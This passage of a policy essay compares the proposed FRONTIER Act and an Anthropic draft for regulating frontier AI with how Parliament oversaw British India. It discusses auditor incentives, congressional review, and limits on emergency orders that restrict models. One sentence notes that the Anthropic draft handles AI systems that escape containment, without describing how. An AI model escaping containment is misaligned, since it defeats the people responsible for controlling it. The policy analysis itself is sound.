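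The evaluators are the draft's weakest part. Bullock expects auditors who compete for developers' business to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Evaluators under the FRONTIER Act would face the same temptation, but the government could revoke their licences. The Council's members had fixed salaries, so they had no such reason to please the people they advised on, although many had ties to the Indian services.

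Indian revenue also paid for the India Office, so the Commons lost its usual annual debate on a minister's salary. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Congress would presumably have to approve the rest of the office's funding, and could use that vote to examine its work.

Regular inquiries into India lapsed after 1858 because no law required them. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were, and would require the Secretary to report on emergency orders at least twice a year. But nobody outside the department would have to review whether the Secretary had used the emergency power well. The Act's override of state laws also has no time limit. An earlier draft limited it to three years, which would have made Congress return to the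 subject, much as the Company's charter renewals made Parliament return to India.

Anthropic's draft would depend even more on Congress's attention. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. Many state safety laws would also lapse, so only a new Act of Congress could tighten the rules. Parliament's record on India is a reason to doubt that legislators will keep returning to a technical subject unless forced to.

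Some of Anthropic's caution is defensible. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch," and the June order had shown how suddenly officials could shut down its models. He also thinks the draft handles company security and AI systems that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act does. But Anthropic was writing rules for itself, so its draft should be read in the same way as Mill's petition for the Company, which made good arguments about procedure and also served his employer's interests.

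### Dependence on one office-holder

The Trump administration's changes of course in 2026 show why both companies and the public might worry about the executive. According to Bullock, the administration spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the White House issued an executive order calling for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test the hacking abilities of advanced models before release. Senior officials also considered requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model. In June the government imposed the export controls on Fable 5, which Bullock calls a de facto licensing regime, and lifted them less than three weeks later.

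New evidence can justify a change of policy, and Mythos had hacking abilities that no earlier model had shown. But the administration also treated Anthropic inconsistently. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes some officials working to remove Anthropic's models from government while others worked to expand access to them. Mill expected policy on India to change when a new minister arrived, but this inconsistency arose under the same president.

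The FRONTIER Act would restrain a president who wanted to stop a model on impulse. Its emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Congress would receive a copy within three days. The Secretary of State for India could send secret orders with far fewer restrictions. Officials could still get round the Act's rule by giving a different reason for restricting a model, such as keeping it from foreigners. Austen Chamberlain similarly said in 1917 that he could lawfully have kept the same telegrams from his Council by marking them secret.

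The bill does much less about a president who does not want to act. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, could ignore the warning without explaining why. State attorneys general could ask to receive verifiers' reports, but only the Secretary could issue an emergency order. The Council of India asked Lord Hartington to pass on its warning about the Ilbert Bill, but he never did, and the procedure the Council had used did not require him to answer. Congress could require the Secretary to reply to each verifier's warning in writing and to send Congress a copy of the reply.
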